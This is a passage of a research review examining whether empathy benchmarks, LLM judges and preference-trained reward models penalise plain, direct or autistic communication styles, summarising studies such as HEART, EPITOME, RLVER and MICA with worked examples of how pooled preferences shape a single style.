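| *HEART* | Human alignment | Manner | Probably warm |
| | Empathic responsiveness | Understanding and manner | Warm |
| | Attunement | Understanding | Close: warm on the feeling, practical on the details |
| | Resonance | Usefulness | Practical |
| | Task-following | Safety and usefulness | Practical |
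| *EQ-Bench 3* | Demonstrated empathy | Understanding and manner | Warm |
| | Pragmatic emotional intelligence | Usefulness | Practical |
| | Depth of insight | Understanding | Practical, narrowly |
| | Social dexterity | Mostly manner | Probably warm |
| | Emotional reasoning | Understanding | Warm, because its reasoning is visible |
| | Validation or challenge | Manner suited to the situation | Depends on what he wants |
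| | Message tailoring | Understanding of the person | Practical |
| | Overall EQ | The judge's general impression | Depends on the judge |

On EPITOME, the warm reply scores 4 out of 6 and the practical reply scores 0, because the benchmark's definition of empathy doesn't include offers of help. If the practical reply began with "I'm so sorry", its score would rise to 2, even though its writer would understand the man no better. The practical reply could win on HEART or EQ-Bench 3, depending on how much weight the judge gives each criterion. These two benchmarks therefore don't automatically penalize plain replies, and any bias against such replies would have to come largely from how judges apply the criteria.

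There is some experimental evidence that a warm manner raises scores. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 15,870 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, either in their original form or rewritten to sound warmer. GPT-4o then judged the models' replies on a counselling benchmark. Average empathy scores were higher after training on the warmer version: 4.28 instead of 3.25 for a Llama model, 4.00 instead of 3.04 for Qwen, and 4.49 instead of 3.19 for DeepSeek.

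The underlying conversations were the same, so the warmer models probably hadn't learned much more about people in distress. But their replies may have differed in content as well as tone, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate style from understanding. Shi and colleagues themselves say that empathy can't be reduced to surface warmth and criticise existing evaluators for relying on "shallow warmth proxies".

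### Most users like validation

The obvious defence of these criteria is that people like to have their feelings acknowledged. Sharma and colleagues applied their scheme to 235,000 interactions on TalkLife, a peer-support network, and found that strongly empathic replies got 45% more likes from the people seeking support than replies with no empathy. Those people were also 79% more likely to start following someone after an empathic exchange. Sharma and colleagues also note that psychotherapy research has linked expressed empathy to better outcomes. HEART's human raters tended to prefer the models' replies, which were full of acknowledgement, although no rubric required them to.

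This is a good argument for validation as a default. When a chatbot knows nothing about a distressed person, a short acknowledgement will probably please more people than it annoys. It may please most autistic people too, but none of these studies asked them separately.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the score. A 45% difference could mean that, of every 100 people, 29 like a validating reply and 20 like a plain one, and the figures don't show how many of the 20 would have disliked the validation. Likes are also an imperfect measure of help. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes than those with none, but 47% more responses. *HEART* similarly says that a slightly awkward reply that names a hard truth may do more good than one that feels nice to read. If a benchmark measures what most people like, we can reasonably call the result popularity, but a lower-scoring reply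 may still be the more empathic one for the person who received it.

A rubric can allow for such people. *EMPA* (2026) tells its judge to adopt the "specific persona's psychological profile", including what that character most needs, so the same reply can score differently with different characters. The designers could write a profile for the man facing eviction in which he wants help with the notice first. This approach still depends on the designers writing varied, realistic characters and on the judge setting aside its own idea of comfort.

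### What agreement between raters can't show

High agreement between raters, which researchers often treat as evidence that a measure is sound, shows that the raters are applying similar standards. Those standards may come from a shared convention, as they may have among EmoBench's four annotators. Low agreement is still a bad sign, because it suggests that the criteria are vague or the raters careless.

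Even a sizeable minority can be hard to see. Suppose that the 100 people in the earlier invented example became raters, and that 90 always preferred the warm reply and ten always preferred the practical one. The chance that two raters picked at random agree is:

(90 × 89 + 10 × 9) / (100 × 99) = 0.82

That 82% is slightly higher than the 79.5% agreement between HEART's human raters. Agreement would also be 82% if there were no minority and everyone departed from the common view on a random tenth of the pairs. The average therefore can't show whether ten people in 100 have a consistently different preference or all 100 occasionally depart from the common view at random.

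Majority voting hides the ten almost completely. If five raters from this pool judge each pair, the practical reply will win the majority in fewer than one pair in 100. An LLM judge that never chose the practical reply would then match the human verdict more than 99% of the time. This does not show that HEART's raters included such a minority, since a pool of only 15 may have had no autistic raters.

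The 85.9% agreement between LLM judges is even less reassuring because the judges are far from independent. They all use the same rubric, and they were probably trained on similar text.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, provide evidence that raters can agree with one another and still differ from the person who needed support. Crowdworkers, language models and three communication experts rated 200 conversations using four schemes, including EPITOME. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, the statistic used for EmoBench's annotators. The median between experts was 0.58, and a language model agreed with them about as well, at 0.60.

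Experts agreed most about behaviour that is easy to see in the text. Median agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 on EPITOME's explorations criterion, but only 0.29 on its interpretations criterion, which covers whether the reply communicates an understanding of the other person. A developer who kept only the most reliable criteria would therefore keep several that count questions and advice, and might drop the one closest to measuring understanding.

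The schemes also differ on what counts as good support. Under EPITOME, telling an anxious person that you have anxiety attacks too can count as a strong interpretation. Kumar and colleagues' Lend an Ear scheme treats shifting the focus to oneself and giving unsolicited advice as faults. Trained raters could apply either rule consistently, so their agreement wouldn't show which rule suits a particular person.

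In one of the four schemes, raters judge how far a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, cared for and so on. Experts agreed fairly well with one another on all nine questions, with medians of 0.55 or higher. But where the people seeking support had rated the replies, the experts' median agreement with them was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate the agreement between the two groups. Politeness could also have lowered the experts' figure, so 0.11 doesn't prove that the experts were wrong about how people felt. Still, experts can agree fairly well with one another while agreeing little with the recipients' ratings.

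As with SECEU, researchers would need to compare autistic and non-autistic raters to detect a neurotypical norm. Here they would need to compare the two groups' choices on each pair of replies, before combining them by vote or average. A benchmark in which users rate the replies to their own messages would avoid the bystander problem, but it would also have to report the groups separately to show whether they want different things.

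## How language models judge autistic communication

Many of the judges that score chatbots for empathy are language models. A judge that misreads direct or literal answers as cold will probably give lower scores to chatbots that answer that way. There is fairly good evidence that one older model faulted literal speakers, but nobody has shown that the same tendency lowers chatbots' empathy scores.

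### Which speaker needs to improve?

In *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, on 300 two-message dialogues. GPT-4o also wrote the dialogues, 100 for each of three situations in which autistic and non-autistic people may misunderstand each other. An autistic team member and two autistic advisers revised them. The second speaker is always direct or literal, a style the researchers describe as common among autistic people.

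Some of the dialogues contain an indirect request. In one, a person asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" and the other replies, "Yes, I checked." Others contain a figure of speech, as when one person says a man's words "cut like a knife" and the other asks, "Is anyone bleeding?" The rest contain a direct remark that could sound rude. In one, a person is thinking of taking up photography, and the other says, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

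The researchers asked GPT-4o to act as a "communication expert" and decide which speaker, if any, needed to improve. It could choose either speaker, both or neither, and had to explain its choice. It judged each dialogue under four conditions: with no added context, with the sentence "One of the two speakers is autistic", with the instruction "Take a neurodiversity-informed stance", and with both additions. The table gives the share of dialogues in which it chose only the direct or literal speaker.

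| Dialogue | No context | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity mentioned | Both mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect request | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Figure of speech | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Blunt remark | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

These are large changes for a sentence or two of context, and most were statistically significant. But in the blunt dialogues, mentioning autism alone made no significant difference.

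GPT-4o almost never chose the first speaker, and it seldom chose both. With more context, its answers mostly moved to "neither", which rose from 29% to 86% for indirect requests. Milton's thesis gives a reason to choose "both", since one person hints and the other misses the hint. Faulting nobody instead of one person is kinder to the literal speaker, but it doesn't help two people who have misunderstood each other.

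The model's explanations described the literal answers to indirect requests as "vague" and "unhelpful", sometimes after acknowledging that they were "technically correct". When a speaker took a figure of speech literally, some explanations attributed this to a failure of comprehension, while others attributed it to sarcasm, "purposeful deflection" or a "lack of empathetic engagement". The explanations described the direct remarks as lacking empathy and tact.

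The accusations of sarcasm are the most worrying because they are wrong about the speaker's intention. Someone who asks whether anybody is bleeding may simply want to know. In one dialogue, the same mistake helped the literal speaker. When told that a woman had a sharp tongue, the speaker asked whether she should be careful not to cut herself, and GPT-4o found no fault because it took the question for witty wordplay.

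When the prompt mentioned autism, GPT-4o sometimes gave the same answer for a new reason. In some explanations, it treated the first speaker as autistic and wrote that the second should therefore have given more detail or been gentler. This reading was possible because the prompt didn't identify the autistic speaker. But in other explanations, it treated the second speaker as autistic and still wrote that this speaker should change, so GPT-4o could fault the direct speaker whichever of the two was autistic.

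### How far the result can be trusted

Haroon and colleagues did not ask people the same question, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o was harsher on literal speakers than a typical non-autistic person would be, or whether autistic people would have disagreed with it. The three autistic people who revised the dialogues checked that the speech was realistic but did not decide who should improve.

The direct speaker also always spoke second. A misunderstanding becomes visible only in the reply, so a model with no opinion about literal speech might still tend to fault whoever replied. The researchers could have checked this by including dialogues in which the direct person speaks first, or the second speaker causes a misunderstanding by being too indirect. This problem affects the figures obtained without context more than the changes between conditions, because the order of speakers was the same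 in every condition.

Two messages are also very little to go on. In a longer exchange, the person asking about tickets could say, "And are there any?" and quickly clear up the misunderstanding. The question encouraged GPT-4o to look for a fault, even though it could answer "neither". Since GPT-4o had written the first drafts, it was also partly judging its own idea of how direct people talk.

The blunt dialogues are the weakest evidence of bias. Telling someone that their last hobby failed and that they shouldn't hope for much from the next one is discouraging as well as direct, and plenty of autistic people would presumably dislike hearing it. GPT-4o accepted some direct remarks, such as "I don't enjoy sand and the ocean" in reply to a suggested beach trip. It objected when a speaker told someone who hoped to learn chess that most people lose interest fast. The researchers think GPT-4o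 was more tolerant when the subject concerned both speakers, but the second reply is also less kind, because it disparages the other person's plans. Such unkindness could explain why GPT-4o still faulted 53% of the blunt speakers when the prompt mentioned both autism and neurodiversity.

The dialogues with figures of speech are better evidence, because taking a phrase literally harms nobody. GPT-4o still faulted the literal speaker in about three quarters of them and hardly ever suggested that the other person speak more plainly. Empathy benchmarks usually don't mention neurodiversity to their judges, so the results without that context are probably the closest to how GPT-4o would behave as a judge.

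The percentages describe only GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well behind the leading ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026, though it would be easy to do because Haroon and colleagues released their dialogues and prompts. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) audits newer models, but it studies how their own responses change when they receive information about neurodivergence.

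### Characters with an autism label

The dialogues test a style of speech, mostly without identifying the speaker as autistic. Other experiments add that label and look at what the model writes about the person. In the second part of their study, Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 arguments between partners about things like neglected chores. They then asked it to choose one partner to be autistic, rewrite the conversation accordingly and explain the changes.

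The autistic partners in the rewritten versions often misread the importance of what had happened, expressed little emotion and apologised once somebody explained. One had broken a laptop, which GPT-4o attributed to "overwhelming feelings". GPT-4o sometimes praised autistic characters as logical and action-oriented, but it also described one as "more focused on logical explanations rather than the emotional nuances of the situation". This description is the study's most relevant finding for empathy scores, because it pairs practical help with a lack of feeling. Haroon and colleagues object that a structured, practical response can be a way of caring.

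But the instructions required a visible difference. A model told to rewrite an argument so that one partner is autistic will naturally use traits associated with autism, and those traits are likely to cause trouble in an argument. The researchers also describe themes without counting how often each appeared. So the exercise shows which stereotypes GPT-4o could produce, but it provides much less evidence about how the model would treat an actual person.

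Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) gave the model less direction in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*. In their virtual world, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled four college students with a group assignment due at five o'clock. One student in each simulation was autistic, and the other three knew it. Each student was the autistic one in 30 of the 120 simulations, so differences in personality or subject of study could not explain the results. After every conversation between two students, the researchers questioned both.

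When asked, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with the other student after 58% of conversations with an autistic student and 43% of conversations with another non-autistic student. When asked whether the other student's neurotype had caused difficulties, autistic characters in mixed pairs said yes 76% of the time, and non-autistic characters 35%.

In 77% of cases, the non-autistic characters said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic characters rated how differently the others had treated them at only 2.2 out of 10 on average, and rated how well they had been treated at 9.2. In their explanations, non-autistic characters were patient, checked on the autistic student's progress and broke down complex ideas, while autistic characters were grateful and sometimes wished for more recognition of their needs. The model wrote in one explanation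 that a supportive approach is "often necessary" with someone on the autism spectrum. It didn't describe non-autistic students as needing anything similar.

Park and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT treats autistic people as socially dependent. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of the characters' answers, so the gap between 76% and 35% shows how that model writes about autistic and non-autistic people, not how real people collaborate. Some of the questions mentioned autism, which may have prompted the model to write that it mattered. That can't explain the difference between 58% and 43%, because the general question about difficulties didn't mention neurotype. But the researchers tested no other label. If they had described one student as shy or recovering from an illness, the model might have written just as much about patience and support.

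The statistical tests also treated 1,336 answers as independent, although they came from only 120 simulations, in which earlier conversations influenced later ones. The very small p-values therefore make the differences look more certain than they are.

In the two-message dialogues, GPT-4o told the literal speaker to improve, while in the simulated student stories, GPT-4o-mini had non-autistic people do the adjusting. Both models presented the autistic or autistic-sounding person as the source of the difficulty. Park and colleagues recommend designing language models around the double empathy problem, so that they present misunderstanding as mutual. That would correct the one-sidedness, but a model trained this way shouldn't also claim that autistic people understand each other especially well, because the evidence for that is weak.

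The replies that an empathy judge scores usually have no label identifying the writer as autistic, so these stereotypes may never affect its scores. They are more likely to matter when a user tells a chatbot that they are autistic.

### Recognising language that demeans autistic people

A third group of studies compares models' judgements with those of autistic people on whether language is ableist, meaning that it demeans disabled people or treats them as defective. *AUTALIC* (2024) is a dataset of sentences, each with its surrounding text, which nine university students labelled for ableism towards autistic people. At least three of the students identified as neurodivergent.

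In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) gave sentences from this dataset to four small open models and compared their responses with the labels two autistic graduate students had agreed on and the students' reasons. The models tended to rely on keywords. They flagged "aspie" and "autie" even when writers were plainly using the words for themselves, as some autistic people do. They accepted sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", although the researchers had shown them 58 examples in which people labelled such language anti-autistic.

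One sentence compared talking to neurotypical people to playing chess with a colour the writer couldn't see. Only one of the four models, Gemma-2, recognised this as a figure of speech. Another model wrote that the sentence normalised autism "by comparing it to invisibility", the kind of literal reading GPT-4o had criticised people for.

In *Annotator Positionality as Signal* (May 2026), Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues extended the work to 12 open models, but tested only eight of them on all seven versions of the prompt. The models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the commercial models that usually serve as judges. The researchers gave more weight to annotators who had more autistic traits, expressed more acceptance of autistic people and showed less bias on a reaction-time test.

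The models' agreement with the weighted labels was little better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.118. They caught about half of the sentences that counted as ableist, but only 17% of the sentences they flagged were ableist by that standard. In a sample of 92 outputs, models flagged "aspie" and "autie" in 68% of the instances where autistic annotators had not. One model flagged a person's own question, "Is that an aspie thing that it bothers me this much", with the explanation that it "reinforces stigma". Rizvi and colleagues caution that a sample this small can show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

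They also argue that an ordinary majority vote underrepresents autistic and autism-accepting annotators. Weighting the votes lowered the models' agreement scores in 84% of model-prompt combinations, but by an average of only 0.012. The most heavily weighted annotator counted for only about a third more than the least heavily weighted one, so the weighting could hardly have changed the scores much.

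The 2026 study found little evidence that models agree more with non-autistic people than with autistic people. When prompts assigned a persona, such as "You are an autistic person", average agreement was 0.099 with the three autistic annotators and 0.098 with the non-autistic ones. *Beyond Keywords* had concluded that models reproduce the judgements of biased people better than those of autistic people, but the 2026 study found the lowest agreement with the most biased annotators, after excluding a safety model that flagged almost everything. All of these figures are so low that the differences between them mean little. The autistic annotators also agreed poorly with one another (kappa = 0.208), so there was no single autistic judgement for the models to match.

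Rizvi and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about attitudes to autistic people, first in its published form and then reworded and mixed with unrelated items. Six of the nine models with usable scores scored as less accepting on the disguised version. The researchers infer that models recognise the published questionnaire and give socially desirable answers. That is plausible, but two of the nine also agreed with nearly all of the 52 unrelated items, including "I am a dishwasher", so their answers are hard to interpret.

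A larger model did better on a related task. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled people compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with comments by trained members of the disability community. They agreed with both equally and significantly preferred GPT-4o's, citing their consistency and accessible style, although they valued the emotional depth of the human comments. The study covered disability in general, so it doesn't contradict the findings on autism. It does suggest that small models' failures may not predict how larger models perform, and that GPT-4o, which faulted literal speakers, could also explain ableism in ways disabled people found convincing.

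Recognising an insult to autistic people is also a different skill from judging how an autistic person talks, though models may rely on surface wording in both tasks. A model that flags "aspie" regardless of who says it might also award marks for "I'm so sorry" regardless of what follows, but these studies didn't test that.

### The missing link to empathy scores

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether an LLM judge that faults direct speakers also gives direct replies lower scores for empathy. Haroon and colleagues asked which speaker should improve, and hardly anyone in their dialogues was seeking emotional support. A judge could fault "Yes, I checked" and still give full marks for empathy to a plain offer to read an eviction notice.

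According to Haroon and colleagues, one audit found that language models scored résumés lower when they listed autism-related achievements, such as scholarships and leadership awards, which is again a response to the label. Chambers and Kelley (2026) studied the writing itself in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, using about 60,000 Reddit posts. An AI-text detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

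The gap is statistically significant but small, and the program was built in 2019 to detect text from GPT-2. The forums also discuss different subjects, which could account for some of the gap. The study is still a useful template for research on empathy judges because it used people's own writing, whereas Haroon and colleagues relied on a language model's first drafts.

Research on LLM judges suggests they may penalize plain replies. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists tone among the known sources of bias, since a judge may mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), models explained diagnoses to imaginary patients, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 rated the explanations for empathy. Explanations for patients with medical training scored lower on affective empathy than those for patients with a high-school education,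 which the paper attributes to a more formal, less emotional style. Shi and colleagues' finding that training on warmer conversations raised empathy scores is consistent with such a penalty. In all of this work, though, the replies may have differed in content as well as tone.

Researchers sometimes instruct an LLM judge to penalize unsolicited advice. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people in the United States comfort characters played by a language model, who described troubles such as losing a job. An LLM judge added points for encouraging the character to say more, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding. As in the Lend an Ear scheme, it subtracted points for faults such as unsolicited advice. This made sense for these characters because the researchers had told the model to play people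 who wanted to feel heard and understood, but it would make less sense for someone who wanted a plan.

Participants' self-rated empathy was unrelated to their scores, a result Kumar and colleagues call the "silent empathy effect". They conclude that people often feel empathy but fail to express it. Some participants may instead have expressed it as advice, which the scoring counted against them. Feedback from an AI coach led participants to give less advice, and independent raters tended to find the resulting conversations more empathic, so the scoring matches what many people prefer. The experiment did not compare autistic with non-autistic participants. If autistic people more often show concern through practical suggestions, they would score lower under these rules even with an impartial judge.

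A language model that is unfamiliar with a group's way of talking may judge it too generously as well as too harshly. In *SPLIT* (2026), a panel of language models rated chatbots' empathic replies in English and Ukrainian. The panel's scores did not drop significantly for the Ukrainian replies, and compared with human raters, it partly overrated how accurately the chatbots had understood the person in those replies. The researchers suspect that the panel relied on surface features of the language. With autistic communication, a judge could make either error, marking down a plain reply that an autistic person would welcome or marking up a conventional one that the same person would find empty.

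To find out, researchers would need replies that are direct and clearly meant to help, unlike "Don't get your hopes up". They could ask autistic and non-autistic people to answer the same messages, then have several current models score the answers using a benchmark's rubric. To isolate the effect of style, they would also need to edit replies into pairs that are identical except that one version includes a sentence of sympathy, and have the people who sent the messages rate both versions.

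They could then repeat the scoring with "Take a neurodiversity-informed stance" added to the prompt. A large change would mean the original scores depended on an unstated assumption about the recipient. The new scores wouldn't necessarily be better. With enough context, GPT-4o excused almost everyone in the figurative dialogues, and a judge that approves of every style can't help a developer choose between two replies.

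## How reward models turn majority preference into a single style

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, even when people disagree about which reply is better. The mathematics of how training settles these disagreements is well understood, but researchers know much less about whether autistic users are worse off as a result.

### From choices to a score

Developers fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies. Each reply gets a score r, and the scores predict the choices:

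P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which *HEART* also used to turn wins and losses into a ranking. If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If one reply leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose that reply 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a two-point lead. With enough choices between the same two replies, the gap between their scores settles at ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of choices for the first reply.

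Take the invented man who has to leave his flat by the 30th, and the warm and practical replies to him. Suppose that 90% of raters choose the warm, validating reply with probability 0.8, and the other 10% choose it with probability 0.2. The pooled rate and the learned gap are:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

ln(0.74 / 0.26) = +1.05

The gap would be +1.39 based on the majority's choices alone and −1.39 based on the minority's. Including the minority reduces the warm reply's lead by about a quarter. Stronger dislike among the minority would make little difference. Even if they never chose the warm reply, the pooled rate would still be 0.72 and the gap +0.94.

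Training favours whichever reply scores higher, so a chatbot trained on this reward may not reproduce the 74-to-26 split. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. With the standard penalty, an ideally trained chatbot gives each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r / β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the original chatbot gave each of the two replies half the time, the trained one would give the warm reply 74% of the time with a β of 1 and more than 98% of the time with a β of 0.25. With no penalty, it would give everyone the warm reply.

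The developers might not notice a problem. If everyone gets the warm reply, people get the reply they would have chosen 74% of the time. Giving each group its own favourite would raise that figure by only six points, to 80%, but for the minority it would rise from 20% to 80%.

The argument about a single style applies only to people whose messages look alike. A reward model scores a reply together with the user's message, so it can learn that "just tell me what to do" calls for a different answer from "I feel awful". The percentages in the example are not estimates of what autistic people want.

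### Preferences pooled over hidden groups

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the general effect of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following or a lapse of attention.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another candidate, averaged over all the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

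The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two replies, but it may not when there are more. Suppose the candidates are a condolence, a practical offer and a list of generic tips. Sixty of 100 raters rank them in that order. The other 40 put the practical offer first, the tips second and the condolence last. The condolence beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The practical offer beats the condolence only 40% of the time, but everyone prefers it to the tips, so its average is 70%. The reward model will score the practical offer highest, although most raters prefer the condolence.

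So pooling doesn't always favour the majority's first choice, and the outcome can depend on which other replies the developers included. But this would rarely help a small minority. If only ten of the 100 raters held the second set of preferences, the practical offer would rank first only if the comparison included at least nine replies as unpopular as the tips.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students applying to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. Mentioning the grant would do more good on average,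 but the choices record only which answer each person preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone. They stop short of recommending that developers simply give more weight to strong preferences, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. They also show that pooling is harmless when people's departures from the average are random and equally spread for every reply, because the reward model then still ranks the replies by average benefit. The concern is with groups that consistently value a particular kind of reply differently, as critics suspect people of different neurotypes do.

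### Detecting the disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's choices.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which criterion each rater had used. When trained on the helpfulness choices alone, one version of the method estimated that the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The estimate was 77% for the harmlessness choices alone and fell to 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between them.

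The researchers then scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range, which penalises replies that do badly by either standard. They tested this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary requests (66% compared with 68%).

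For empathy, the same caution might favour a reply that few people dislike, such as a brief acknowledgement followed by practical help. But the method wouldn't show which users want the acknowledgement. It treats random inconsistency as another kind of hidden context, so, like the agreement rates between raters, it couldn't distinguish a consistent minority from that inconsistency.

A more direct remedy is to give the reward model information about the person. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, PARL (2026), which infers a personal scoring rubric from a user's history. Someone who wants plain replies could then get them without having to explain why, though a new user has no history to learn from.

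### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Some researchers have built rewards specifically for empathy instead of asking raters to choose between replies. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took the reward from a simulated user played by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or praise. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about whether the reply suits that intention and raises or lowers the user's mood by up to ten points on a 0–100 scale. The reward is the final mood divided by 100. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a cruder reward of +1, 0 or −1 for the simulated user's next emotion, alongside a reward for completing the user's task.

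RLVER calls its reward "verifiable" because it follows from set reasoning steps, and cites evidence that the mood scores correlate with scores on an established questionnaire about relationships. During training, however, the only standard is DeepSeek-V3's prediction of how the person would feel.

The simulated users vary in how they communicate. A language model generates each one's age, gender, occupation, habits, hobbies and speaking style from three sample sentences and a trait such as being active or passive. One is an impatient singing teacher who gets angry at anything that gets in the way of solving a problem. The template doesn't include neurotype.

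Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a test with the same kind of simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. Training also moved Qwen2.5-7B from about −4.5 to above +4 on a scale that runs from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The scale puts solutions and empathy at opposite ends, so a reply that shows understanding by solving the problem has no clear place on it.

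This shift is surprising given what the simulated users wanted. In half of the 500 training scenarios, they secretly wanted advice, an analysis of the problem or of other people's motives, or help with self-reflection. In the other half, they wanted to be listened to, praised, deeply empathised with or told they were not at fault. Yet advice stayed rare throughout training, while use of what the researchers call "deep empathy" increased more than eightfold in the best run.

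The instructions may be part of the reason. The chatbot was told to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, and to keep the conversation "warm and natural". In the prompt for writing the simulated users' backgrounds, the users' goal was to fulfil the hidden intention first, "rather than seeking specific advice". Wang and colleagues also describe advice and problem analysis as "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward keeps the model from exploiting.

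But the original model failed in 76% of its test conversations, so some of the shift may have corrected a habit of giving advice too soon. Advice tended to lower the simulated users' moods early in training but to raise them by the end of the best run, which suggests that the model had learned when to offer it. We would need separate scores for each hidden intention, rather than an average, to tell whether the users who wanted advice were served as well as those who wanted comfort.

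Another experiment used simulated users who revealed less about their feelings and needs and were harder to please. Models trained with these users did worse than models trained with more open ones, even when tested on equally reserved users. On that test, the best model trained with the more open users scored 59.6, and its counterpart trained with the reserved users scored 44.7. Wang and colleagues think reserved users give a model too little feedback to learn from. This could be a problem for people who don't readily express emotion, including some people with alexithymia. But the researchers changed strictness and reserve together, and they didn't model the reserved users on autistic people.

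### Measuring the distance to a satisfied user

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, built their reward on *EMPA*, in which every simulated user begins with unmet needs for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. Here affective empathy includes validating and soothing the person's feelings, and proactive empathy means making them more able or willing to act. The three needs are coordinates in space, and the origin stands for a user whose needs have all been met. The distance still to go is:

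distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

An LLM judge decides how far each reply moves the user along each axis, and the reply's reward is the distance before it minus the distance after it. MICA also credits a reply for later progress in the conversation, since good support may take a few turns to have an effect.

A hypothetical user starts at (−2, −3, −6), a distance of 7 from the origin, and her greatest need is proactive empathy. A reply that moves her two points toward the origin on the affective axis leaves her 6.40 away and earns a reward of 0.60. A reply that moves her two points on the proactive axis leaves her 5.39 away and earns 1.61, nearly three times as much. Unlike a single score for everyone, this reward depends on what each user needs. Under the published formula, validation can lower the reward if the user has already had enough of it.

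The reward can distinguish between kinds of empathy only as well as the judge does. In a sample conversation, a woman describes learning to parallel park, and the model praises or validates her in each of its 12 replies. The judge gave 11 of those replies exactly one point on each of the three axes. If this is typical, the judge also credits validation as cognitive and proactive empathy, and differences between users' needs affect the reward less than the formula suggests. But this is only one conversation, and validation suited it because the woman was celebrating a success.

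EMPA's character profiles include preferred styles of support and how receptive the person is at first. Zhang and colleagues generated 727 training scenarios and describe how these vary in topic, emotion and difficulty, but don't mention neurotype. The difficult scenarios involve more introspection and inner conflict.

Training with MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's EMPA score from 15.7 to 58.2. Gains were much smaller on tests that didn't supply the training reward. Across four models, scores rose by 1.7 to 4.0 points on EmoBench and by 1.3 to 4.2 points on EQ-Bench.

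Zhang and colleagues also trained models with three different judges and found that the choice changed EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular judge, but all three could share a convention about what support sounds like. When the researchers gave more weight to long-term progress, conversations grew from about 27 turns to 32. They considered this desirable because good support "often requires sustained interaction rather than rapid closure", a convention that someone who wants one clear answer might not share.

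### Empathy set by the task

*From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) drew its standard partly from real users. It used 672 conversations in which people said beforehand how much empathy they wanted from a chatbot and afterwards how much they had perceived. People wanted much more empathy when dealing with distress or personal problems than when learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. The more empathy they perceived, the more satisfied they tended to be (correlation 0.64).

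The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups of tasks and trained an "expert adapter" for each, a small add-on that changes how the main model replies. Two of the researchers designed the target pattern of empathy for each group, drawing on their backgrounds in fields such as affective science and human-computer interaction. GPT-4o then rewrote conversations to follow or violate these patterns.

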